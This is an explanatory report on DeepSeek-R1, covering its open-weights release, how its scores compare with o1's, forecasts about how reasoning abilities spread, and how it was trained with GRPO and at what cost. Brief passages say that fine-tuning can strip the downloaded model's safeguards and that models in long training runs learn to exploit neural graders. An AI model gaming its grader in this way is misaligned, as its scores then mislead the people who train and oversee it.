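# DeepSeek-R1 as a test of predictions about the spread of reasoning models

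## Reasoning models, open weights and the January 2025 release

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. Developers call it a reasoning model because it was trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, the chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but kept its method secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download, along with a technical report on how it had trained them. The release was an early chance to check predictions that researchers and policy analysts had already made about how fast abilities like o1's would spread, to whom, and who would lose out.

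### How developers make and run a language model

Developers first pre-train a language model on enormous amounts of text, from which it learns patterns. The resulting base model has a great deal of general knowledge but has not yet learned to follow instructions or to reason at length. Pre-training often uses more computation than any other stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

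Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good responses and adjust it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule rewards the better ones, and training makes similar responses more likely. The rule can be as simple as checking whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the conventional order. Reasoning models get most of their new ability from the reinforcement learning. After post-training, developers deploy the model and users start sending it questions.

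Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model on a task. R1's base model has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a fragment of a word). DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token in training and two in use. That puts pre-training at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a very long answer of 32,768 tokens at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵. By this estimate, pre-training took as much compute as generating more than a billion such answers.

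The developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for inference on every question, or passes that cost on to customers. Inference costs more for a reasoning model because the model also has to generate the text of its chain of thought.

### o1 and its two charts

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), emphasized results on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1-preview solved 45% and the full o1 solved 74%.

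Two charts in the announcement did more than the scores to change how people thought about the field. Both plot o1's accuracy on the AIME against compute. On the training chart the horizontal axis is the compute that OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning, and on the inference chart it is the compute that o1 spent working on the exam. Accuracy rises steadily in both. But the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so that equal steps to the right stand for equal multiples of compute. A straight line on such a chart has the form

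accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

which means that every tenfold increase in compute buys the same b percentage points. Suppose b were 15 (an invented figure). Thirty points would then take a hundred times the compute, and forty-five points a thousand times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such charts look like healthy progress until the reader notices the axis. The line must also bend somewhere, since nobody can score above 100%.

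Reasoning soon proved slow in practice. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o1 results* that o1 needed 70 hours for 400 tasks that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the compute axis on OpenAI's training chart for o1 can only mean compute for reasoning training. If it meant total compute, OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 on base models whose pre-training was far from finished, which makes little sense. The chart therefore leaves out the compute used to train the base model, and anyone hoping to reproduce o1's results needed a good base model first.

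A model can use inference compute for a longer chain of thought or for more attempts at the same problem. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when taking the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separately trained scoring model picked from 1,000 attempts. Users can get this kind of improvement without retraining anything, provided they have access to the model and can pay.

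Developers can also use inference compute during training, for instance by running a model many times and training it on the results. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, treats the split between training and deployment as the more important question about the new approach. Models such as o1 and R1 use inference compute in deployment, so they need it again for each use. If developers use it in post-training instead, later users benefit from the improved model without having to repeat that computation.

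OpenAI showed users a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the raw text. The company said it wanted to keep the unedited reasoning available for monitoring, and it also cited competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore had two curves, a set of scores and very little information about the method. After R1's release, Ball (2025) recalled in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that many observers had assumed OpenAI was years ahead of any foreign competitor.

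### What open weights give a user

Someone who pays for access to a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer sees the traffic, sets the price, filters requests, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. With open weights, users can download the model, run it on their own machines without sending their data to the developer, study its internals, and train it further. DeepSeek cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

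People who download the model can also remove its safeguards. DeepSeek's own service screens conversations against a list of keywords and has a second model review them for risk, but downloaded copies don't include this screening. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* rates the safety of the model without it as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and acknowledges that further fine-tuning could undo the protections trained into the model.

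DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive licence long used for software. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model, provided they keep the copyright notice, and it offers no warranty. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) added that customers could use the outputs of its paid interface to train other models. That permission covers distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

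The same note called R1 "fully open-source". Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) disagreed in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, because DeepSeek did not release the training data. "Open weights" is the more accurate term. The model is free to download, but running the full R1 requires server hardware far more powerful than an ordinary computer.

### From the preview to the sell-off

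DeepSeek was founded in May 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, R1-Lite, on its website. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model performed at o1-preview's level on the AIME and published its own version of OpenAI's inference chart, with scores rising as the chain of thought grew longer. Users could read the reasoning as the model wrote it. The company promised open models but gave no date, as The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted.

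In late December DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model without o1-style reasoning. Its base version became the foundation for R1.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. On the same day another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 and reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME. Neither company could have achieved its results by copying the other's finished model, so the approach was evidently within reach of more than one laboratory.

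The wider public noticed about a week later. DeepSeek had launched a phone app on 10 January, and by 26 or 27 January (accounts differ by a day) it had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) described the app as running on V3. Users had to press a button marked "DeepThink" to use R1, so we cannot tell from the download figures how many people wanted the app for its reasoning.

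On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, closed down 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). By mid-afternoon, the Nasdaq index was down more than 3%, and Vistra, a power company popular with investors betting on data centres, was down by more than a quarter (McKenna, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, 2025). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke of "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry (DW, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025).

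Investors feared that the world would need fewer chips if a strong model cost so little to train. The widely quoted figure of under $6 million was DeepSeek's estimate for V3, not R1. Nvidia replied by calling R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling". Test time is another name for inference, and a model that thinks longer does need more chips to serve each user. The sell-off also came oddly late, a month after V3 and its cost became public and a week after R1 did. It strongly suggests that investors were surprised, but it is rather poor evidence of what had changed in the technology.

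### How R1 scored beside o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the December 2024 version of o1, which was somewhat stronger than the version OpenAI had described in September. The table shows selected results from *DeepSeek-R1*. Figures are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses ratings like those in chess.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
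| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering tasks | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 perform about equally well on mathematics and competitive programming. R1's lead on the AIME is less than a tenth of one question on a 15-question paper. R1 trails o1 on graduate-level science and code editing, and trails badly on obscure facts. Describing R1 as "about o1's level" is fair for problems with checkable answers but too generous for the model as a whole.

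DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports instead of testing the model, because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China. Using reported scores matters more for reasoning models than for older ones, since a reasoning model's score depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. DeepSeek capped R1 at 32,768 tokens per answer, but the comparison does not give a corresponding limit for o1.

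A model can also do well because the test questions were in its training data. DeepSeek filtered out passages that matched test questions, but acknowledges that its filter would miss paraphrases. R1's score of 78.8% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, almost the same as its AIME score, is somewhat reassuring because the olympiad took place after the base model's training data ended. R1 also did well in an outside test. On 24 January it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers.

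### Why the release served as a test

Alibaba's Qwen team released an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in 2024, before R1 came out. In the results that DeepSeek published alongside R1, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 44.0% on the AIME, almost the same as o1-preview, but only 54.5% on graduate-level science, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. R1 was the first model with open weights to come close to the full o1 across mathematics, science and programming, and its licence let almost anyone use it.

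Predictions about the spread of reasoning models depend on what it costs to train one, whether others can copy it, what users must spend to run it, and how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. OpenAI sold access to o1 and published its scores, but while o1 was the only model at its level, outsiders could do little more than guess at most of these. With R1, they could read the training method, try it on other base models, train small models on R1's answers, and measure what the full model needed to run. According to Epoch AI, leading developers generally don't disclose how they train reasoning models, and DeepSeek is the main exception.

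The missing training data limits the exercise, because nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the work exactly. DeepSeek was also far from a typical newcomer. Ball points out that its parent fund had long experience with large-scale AI systems and hardware, and that DeepSeek had bought many Nvidia chips. Its success is therefore strong evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do within months of o1, but much weaker evidence of what a university group or a small start-up could do. The technique did keep spreading, and a year later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described inference scaling, the practice of using more compute at inference time to get better answers, as widespread across multiple developers.

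## What had been predicted before the release

Researchers and commentators had put at least five relevant claims on record before 20 January 2025. The oldest, from November 2023, is about the falling cost of training and predates o1 by ten months. Two posts from September 2024 are about what outsiders could do to an open model after its release. The last two, from December 2024 and January 2025, are about the cost of running a reasoning model. DeepSeek had already shown its preview of R1 by then, so these two don't count as predictions that a Chinese company would build a reasoning model.

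### Cheaper training helps rich and poor developers alike

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to ask who gains when training gets cheaper. They attribute the fall in cost to better chips and algorithms. The number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the compute needed for that level of accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

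Their model has three quantities: the money i that a developer spends on training compute, the number of operations b that the money buys, and the performance p of the finished model. Hardware turns money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which shifts the whole curve linking spending to performance. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given level of spending buys better performance, which also helps the richest developers.

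A hypothetical example shows how a follower can match an old record without gaining on the leader. Suppose performance equals 10 × log₁₀(E × i), where E is efficiency, which starts at 1, and i is investment in dollars. A leader who spends $100 million scores 80, and a follower who spends $1 million scores 60. If efficiency improves a hundredfold and spending stays the same, the follower scores 80, but the leader scores 100 and is still 20 points ahead.

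Pilz and colleagues conclude that new abilities, including dangerous ones, will usually appear first at the companies that spend most, then spread to smaller companies and eventually to individuals. In a summary for policy readers, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before many poorer groups can reproduce an ability the "critical period", and want governments to use it to prepare defences. They expect this period to be short but don't say how many months it will last, which makes the claim hard to refute.

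The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The paper then relaxes all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending steeply, from about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing similar for GPT-4, so rivals learn of its discoveries mainly through leaks, from staff who change jobs, or by making the same discoveries independently. Both changes should widen the leader's advantage.

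Publishing weights works differently, because other people then don't have to pay for training at all. The access effect therefore applies to DeepSeek, which had to train R1, but hardly to the people who downloaded it.

Followers can also catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving leaders almost nothing to gain since. R1 and o1 were likewise so close to full marks on MATH-500 that neither could have been far ahead, so their near-tie is weak evidence about whether the performance effect had stopped working.

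*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives figures that suggest how fast the access effect should work. It cites an estimate that the algorithms behind language models double in efficiency every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. If chips also double in value for money every two years, a fixed level of ability becomes about 800 times cheaper after five years. Kembery quotes a similar projection, a thousandfold fall, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and calculates from it that matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much in 2029 as a family car.

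But over the four months between o1-preview and R1, the same rates would have cut the cost by little more than a third. That isn't enough for a developer with a fraction of OpenAI's resources to catch up by January. If DeepSeek matched o1 so soon, it must have been fairly close already, found savings well ahead of the trend, or learned something from OpenAI's results. R1's early arrival is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the access effect, and its training cost is more relevant.

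Kembery finished the dissertation at Cambridge in July 2024, before o1, and posted a lightly edited version that December. It predicts that small, modified and openly published models will spread abilities beyond the reach of rules designed for giant training runs. Part of the argument is about "capability keys", Kembery's term for prompting methods and fine-tuning recipes that improve a finished model without repeating its training. Kembery cites a 2023 estimate that some of these techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. People can share the techniques online as text. Kembery was cautious about timing and noted that progress on small models might hit unknown limits.

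### Abilities that published weights might conceal

On 14 September 2024, two days after the release of o1, Nesov (2024) argued in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* that open models might be less harmless than they seemed. The largest, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, were roughly as good as GPT-4 and did not seem capable of dangerous reasoning. But o1 showed that post-training could make a model of about that quality produce long, useful chains of thought. If outsiders learned to do the same, they could apply it to weights that were already public.

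Nesov called the unused potential an "overhang". Post-training at the time used many examples and ratings written by people, which are slow to collect. Nesov thought that o1 might have needed a lot of them, in which case few outsiders could copy it. Another possibility was training like that of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which got its ability from computation with no additional data. Nesov reasoned that if the next generation of chatbots could do the labelling, anyone could cheaply add o1-style reasoning to an open model.

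In January 2025, a commenter on another LessWrong post pointed out a weakness in the comparison with AlphaZero. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so the program always gets a reliable score. Nobody has an equally reliable score for a book summary or a mathematical proof written in ordinary English. The argument is therefore strongest for problems where a computer can check the answer, such as sums with a known result or code that can be tested.

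Nesov was most concerned that companies would publish a model's weights before anyone had tested it with reasoning training. The company and outside evaluators would test the model without that training, since only the leading laboratories knew how to do it. The model would seem safe, and the company would publish it. A few months later the method would be widely known, and with reasoning training the model would cross thresholds it had stayed below in testing. Nesov expected the first important case to be Llama 4, with a training compute of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

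R1 fits this scenario only in part. It came out less than four weeks after V3, an even shorter gap than Nesov had imagined. But DeepSeek already had R1-Lite when it released V3, so it knew what reasoning training could do. V3's pre-training also took less than a hundredth of the compute that Nesov had in mind. A better test would be a base model that one organisation published without reasoning training and someone else later turned into a reasoning model at low cost.

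In the discussion under the post, Nesov mentioned that the ability could also be copied by training cheaper models on the chains of thought of larger ones. This requires access to those chains, which OpenAI hid for o1. The original post had listed a large leak of them as one thing that would make o1 easier to reproduce. Another participant claimed to have heard "on good authority" that something much like o1's technique already worked on open models for very little money, but offered no details.

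Later that month, *Beware of the new scaling paradigm* (2024) appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The post quotes Nesov at length, so it doesn't count as independent support, and it drops most of the conditions. It argues that anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune an open model for complex reasoning over long periods. The author feared that the next generation of open models could enable "a major misuse incident" if rogue actors used them.

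The phrase "enough computing power" could mean the compute to fine-tune a model once or the compute to run the fine-tuned model on difficult problems day after day. The post also quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who wanted later models to think for hours, days or even weeks and said that inference would cost more. If the frightening abilities appear only after days of computation, a rogue actor would need a lot of computing power as well as the downloaded model.

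### Who could afford to run a reasoning model

Four months later, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (Kidd, 2025) drew the more reassuring conclusion. Kidd posted it on LessWrong on 14 January, six days before R1 came out. The main evidence was o3, the successor to o1 that OpenAI had announced in December. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average crowd worker scores 75%.

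If models can perform better by thinking longer, a company can get the same performance from a smaller model. Kidd expected smaller models to be easier to steal, because their files are smaller, but harder to use. A terrorist group that stole one would struggle to find the money or machines to get much out of it. A country with more chips and electricity could outcompete another with the same weights. Kidd had theft in mind, but the argument applies equally to downloaded models.

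If fewer people could run a model at full strength, that would reduce the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each do something harmful on their own, it takes only one reckless person for it to happen. Kidd also worried less about a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, because nobody could do that at $3,000 a task.

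The same post notes that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. If that rate held, a $3,000 task would cost $300 after one year and $3 after three. The barrier Kidd describes would then last a few years at most for any particular ability, but it would keep returning for the newest and most expensive ones. Pilz and colleagues had described a similar pattern for training, in which a fixed ability gets cheaper while the frontier advances.

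The best-known reply came from the writer Gwern, who thought Kidd had misjudged what models like o1 were for. In Gwern's view, much of their purpose was to produce clean worked examples for training their successors. A company could repeat this process until a better model cost no more to run than an ordinary one, and outsiders might never see the expensive versions in between. Gwern compared search at inference time to a stimulant whose immediate boost soon levels off.

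If Gwern was right, high running costs would not protect any laboratory from competition for long, because the final product is cheap. But Gwern also expected OpenAI to pull away from its rivals, and wrote of DeepSeek that "they can't get the big iron they need to compete". Another participant disagreed about who would own the cheap models, expecting other laboratories to copy the approach and outsiders to distil the leaders' models to get a head start.

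Governments had a different reason to care about running costs. Since 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 23 December 2024 the podcast ChinaTalk released *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation between its host, Jordan Schneider; the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*; and Lennart Heim of RAND, a research institute, who had co-written the paper on the access effect. Heim explained that a model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one occupies its chips for ten times as long. Schneider concluded that countries would need far more chips, and that inference scaling therefore strengthened the case for export controls. Heim replied, "Exactly." Miller mostly asked questions, so the claim is mainly Schneider's and Heim's.

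Heim said that export controls act slowly, by limiting how many chips a country can accumulate, and do not stop a company from training a good model next month. He expected a shortage to show first in deployment, where a company might be able to serve one million users instead of ten million. It would then earn less and have less to spend on chips for the next model. The controls would lose their effect if compute no longer mainly determined what models could do. Heim also said that any given ability gets easier to obtain over time, which makes it awkward to build a security policy around keeping one ability from a rival.

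Miller pointed out that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, and suggested that either Chinese companies weren't short of chips or demand was lower than expected. The usage limits on DeepSeek's preview were a similar hint. A participant in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a LessWrong discussion of the preview, noted that DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day with its reasoning model, while OpenAI allowed paying subscribers 30 a week with o1-preview. The participant assumed that DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to run its model, but admitted to being confused. DeepSeek might instead have been subsidizing the service to attract users, and nobody outside the company could check without the weights.

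Four weeks before DeepSeek published R1, Heim said in the conversation that if DeepSeek or others published their models, outsiders would learn more about how much compute reasoning required. He also expected DeepSeek and academic researchers to find new ways to use inference compute within the next year.

### How much thinking does a task need?

*Beware of the new scaling paradigm* and Kidd's post imply opposing predictions about R1. It should have greatly increased the number of people able to do dangerous things if open weights make reasoning available to anyone, but only slightly if reasoning is too expensive for most people to use. Both authors accept that the weights can spread and that longer thinking gives better results, but they make different assumptions about how much inference a harmful or useful task requires.

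A simple formula helps here. Suppose each attempt at a task costs c dollars and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and that the user can recognise a success. The expected cost is then

c / q.

At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per attempt, a task that the model gets right half the time costs 10 cents on average. A task that it gets right once in 10,000 attempts costs $500, or $50,000 if each attempt needs a chain of thought a hundred times longer. Anyone could afford 10 cents, but a price of $50,000 would stop most individuals, though not a company or a government.

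*Beware of the new scaling paradigm* cites the results of a specially trained version of o1 on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model placed in the 49th percentile under competition conditions and reached the gold-medal standard when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. Someone with the weights and modest hardware would therefore get roughly the performance of a middling contestant, and would have to spend much more on running the same model to reach the gold-medal standard.

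The formula also holds only if the user can tell when an attempt has worked. Contest software checks this automatically, but a would-be poisoner with 10,000 suggested recipes would have to test them without such help, which would take much longer than generating them. In the discussion of Kidd's post, one participant observed that search gets harder as checking answers becomes less reliable. For such tasks, extra inference may be of little use, even to users with large budgets, and the quality of the first few answers matters more.

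Neither author estimated how much inference any specific harmful task would take, and both could easily be right about different tasks. Outsiders can use R1's weights to measure how much inference one attempt takes, but to settle the disagreement they would also need to know how many attempts a dangerous task takes and how well a user could judge the results.

The claim about export controls depends instead on the total number of answers a whole country wants. If reasoning became ten times cheaper and people used it twenty times as much, the country would need twice as much inference compute. A low price per answer would count against Kidd but do little to weaken Schneider's argument.

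### Observations that would count for or against each claim

The table restates the claims as outcomes that people could observe after R1's release. The access and performance effects have separate rows because one could occur without the other. The table omits Toby Ord's essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, because it dates from February 2025, after R1, and is an interpretation of what had happened, not a forecast.

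| Claim | Date | R1 preview already out? | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access effect: more developers can afford a given ability (Pilz and colleagues) | November 2023 | No | Developers with smaller budgets match o1, at a training cost that keeps falling | Matching o1 continues to cost about what it cost OpenAI |
| Performance effect: the biggest spenders keep their lead (Pilz and colleagues) | November 2023 | No | Leading companies soon move well ahead of R1 on tests with room for improvement | Open models stay level with the leaders on such tests |
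| Open models hide ability that cheap training can unlock (Nesov) | September 2024 | No | Outsiders add strong reasoning to older open models, with little human labelling | The gains are small, or depend on large amounts of human-written data |
| Anyone with enough compute can make an open model reason (*Beware of the new scaling paradigm*) | September 2024 | No | Individuals and small groups build capable reasoners and can afford to run them on hard tasks | Only well-equipped organisations manage it |
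| Inference scaling strengthens the case for chip controls (ChinaTalk) | December 2024 | Yes | Chinese companies have good models but too few chips to serve their users | They serve reasoning models widely despite the controls, or compute stops mattering much |
| High running costs limit who can use a model fully (Kidd) | January 2025 | Yes | Most people who download R1 can't afford the inference that hard tasks need | Cheap hosting or small distilled versions provide most of the ability |

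Some of these tests are much easier to run than others. Researchers can try Nesov's in a few weeks with an old base model and a modest budget. Testing the performance effect takes longer, because a follower may catch up for a month or two just before the leader's next release. The export-control test is the hardest to interpret from outside the company, because a company that limits its service might be short of chips or money, or might have had more visitors than it planned for.

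## How DeepSeek trained R1 and what the reported cost covers

Nesov had left open whether o1-style training needed large amounts of human-written material, which few outsiders could collect. R1-Zero, the experimental model that DeepSeek published alongside R1, learned to reason at length without being fine-tuned on worked examples. A program checked its answers, and training reinforced the good ones. The run was cheap, using 512 chips for a little over eight days, but it started from a base model that had already cost more than $5 million to train. Commentators spent early 2025 arguing about which costs to count.

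### R1-Zero's training loop

DeepSeek began with the base version of V3 and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The team suspected that human examples would hold the model to human ways of solving problems. It put each question into a short template that asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step then had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 answers in all.
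2. A program scored each answer by fixed rules.
3. The program compared each score with the average for the same question.
4. Training adjusted the weights so that better-than-average answers became more likely and worse ones less likely.

The score gave equal weight to correctness and to proper use of the tags. To check correctness, the program compared a mathematical result with a reference answer or ran submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

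DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. If the G answers to a question receive scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model writes four answers, and that correctness and format are worth one point each. One answer is right and properly formatted (2 points), two are wrong but properly formatted (1 point each), and one is wrong and badly formatted (0 points). The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the last. The middle two have almost no influence.

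To save time, the model wrote 8,192 answers at once, enough for 16 updates. By the last of these the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. GRPO allows for this with the ratio ρᵢ, the probability of answer i under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximizes

average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip function keeps the ratio within a range set by ε, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability drastically based on one batch. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

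The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. Its results do not seem to be much better, since DeepSeek found that a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model.

The formula also explains why the base model matters so much. If all 16 answers to a question get the same score, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in five tries produces at least one right answer in 97% of groups of 16, compared with 15% for a model that solves it once in a hundred tries. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same point about sparse rewards, and concludes that having a good, cheap and fast base model is most of the challenge.

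R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME and reached 77.9% by the end of its 10,400 steps. Its answers grew longer without any instruction to do so. On the hardest of five levels in a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

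DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's base model had already seen a good deal of written-out reasoning in V3's pre-training text, and that some of the web pages in that text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The company says it did not add such material deliberately. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits that the base model already had in a weak form, and a base model trained on different text might respond less well to it.

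### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, followed instructions poorly and was weak at writing. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages.

The first stage was a "cold start", fine-tuning on a few thousand long chains of thought. The supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes how DeepSeek made them. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each problem, and filters kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model imitated those rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results. R1's first-person reasoning style comes from this stage. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style reflects the company's own engineering and may lead users to trust the model too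 much.

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. The extra reward slightly lowered accuracy but made the text easier to read.

DeepSeek then had the resulting model write several answers to each question in a large set and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. The team added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, some from V3's fine-tuning data, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on the combined set. At an average of 5,355 tokens each, the examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the amount used in pre-training.

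The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, which combined rule-based scores with scores from networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the final 400 steps because it had seen the helpfulness reward keep rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the model's scores after each stage. In the table, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval compares its general answers with another model's. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

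| After | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (separate model) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Second reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

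After the cold start, the model scored almost 19 points below R1-Zero on the AIME and needed two more stages to make up the difference. The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on graduate-level science, where R1-Zero had matched o1. R1-Zero also did better on the 2024 Chinese olympiad, with 88.1% to R1's 78.8%. The extra stages helped very little with pure mathematics and science, but they improved programming and made R1 a product that ordinary people could use.

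A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* quoted the ARC Prize team's view that R1-Zero was "significantly more important than R1". That seems right for predictions about the spread of reasoning models, since R1-Zero showed that a developer could do without costly human demonstrations. But the training still required human work. DeepSeek needed roughly 80,000 questions whose answers a program could check, and it left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to mark automatically. It had an older model write candidate tests for thousands of programming problems that lacked public ones, then kept the tests that distinguished correct solutions from faulty ones.

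### The two cost accounts

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave the cost of training the base model in December 2024. DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of the reasoning stage until the Nature supplement came out the following September, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek calculated both costs from GPU-hours, each being one Nvidia H800 AI chip running for one hour, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour.

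| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
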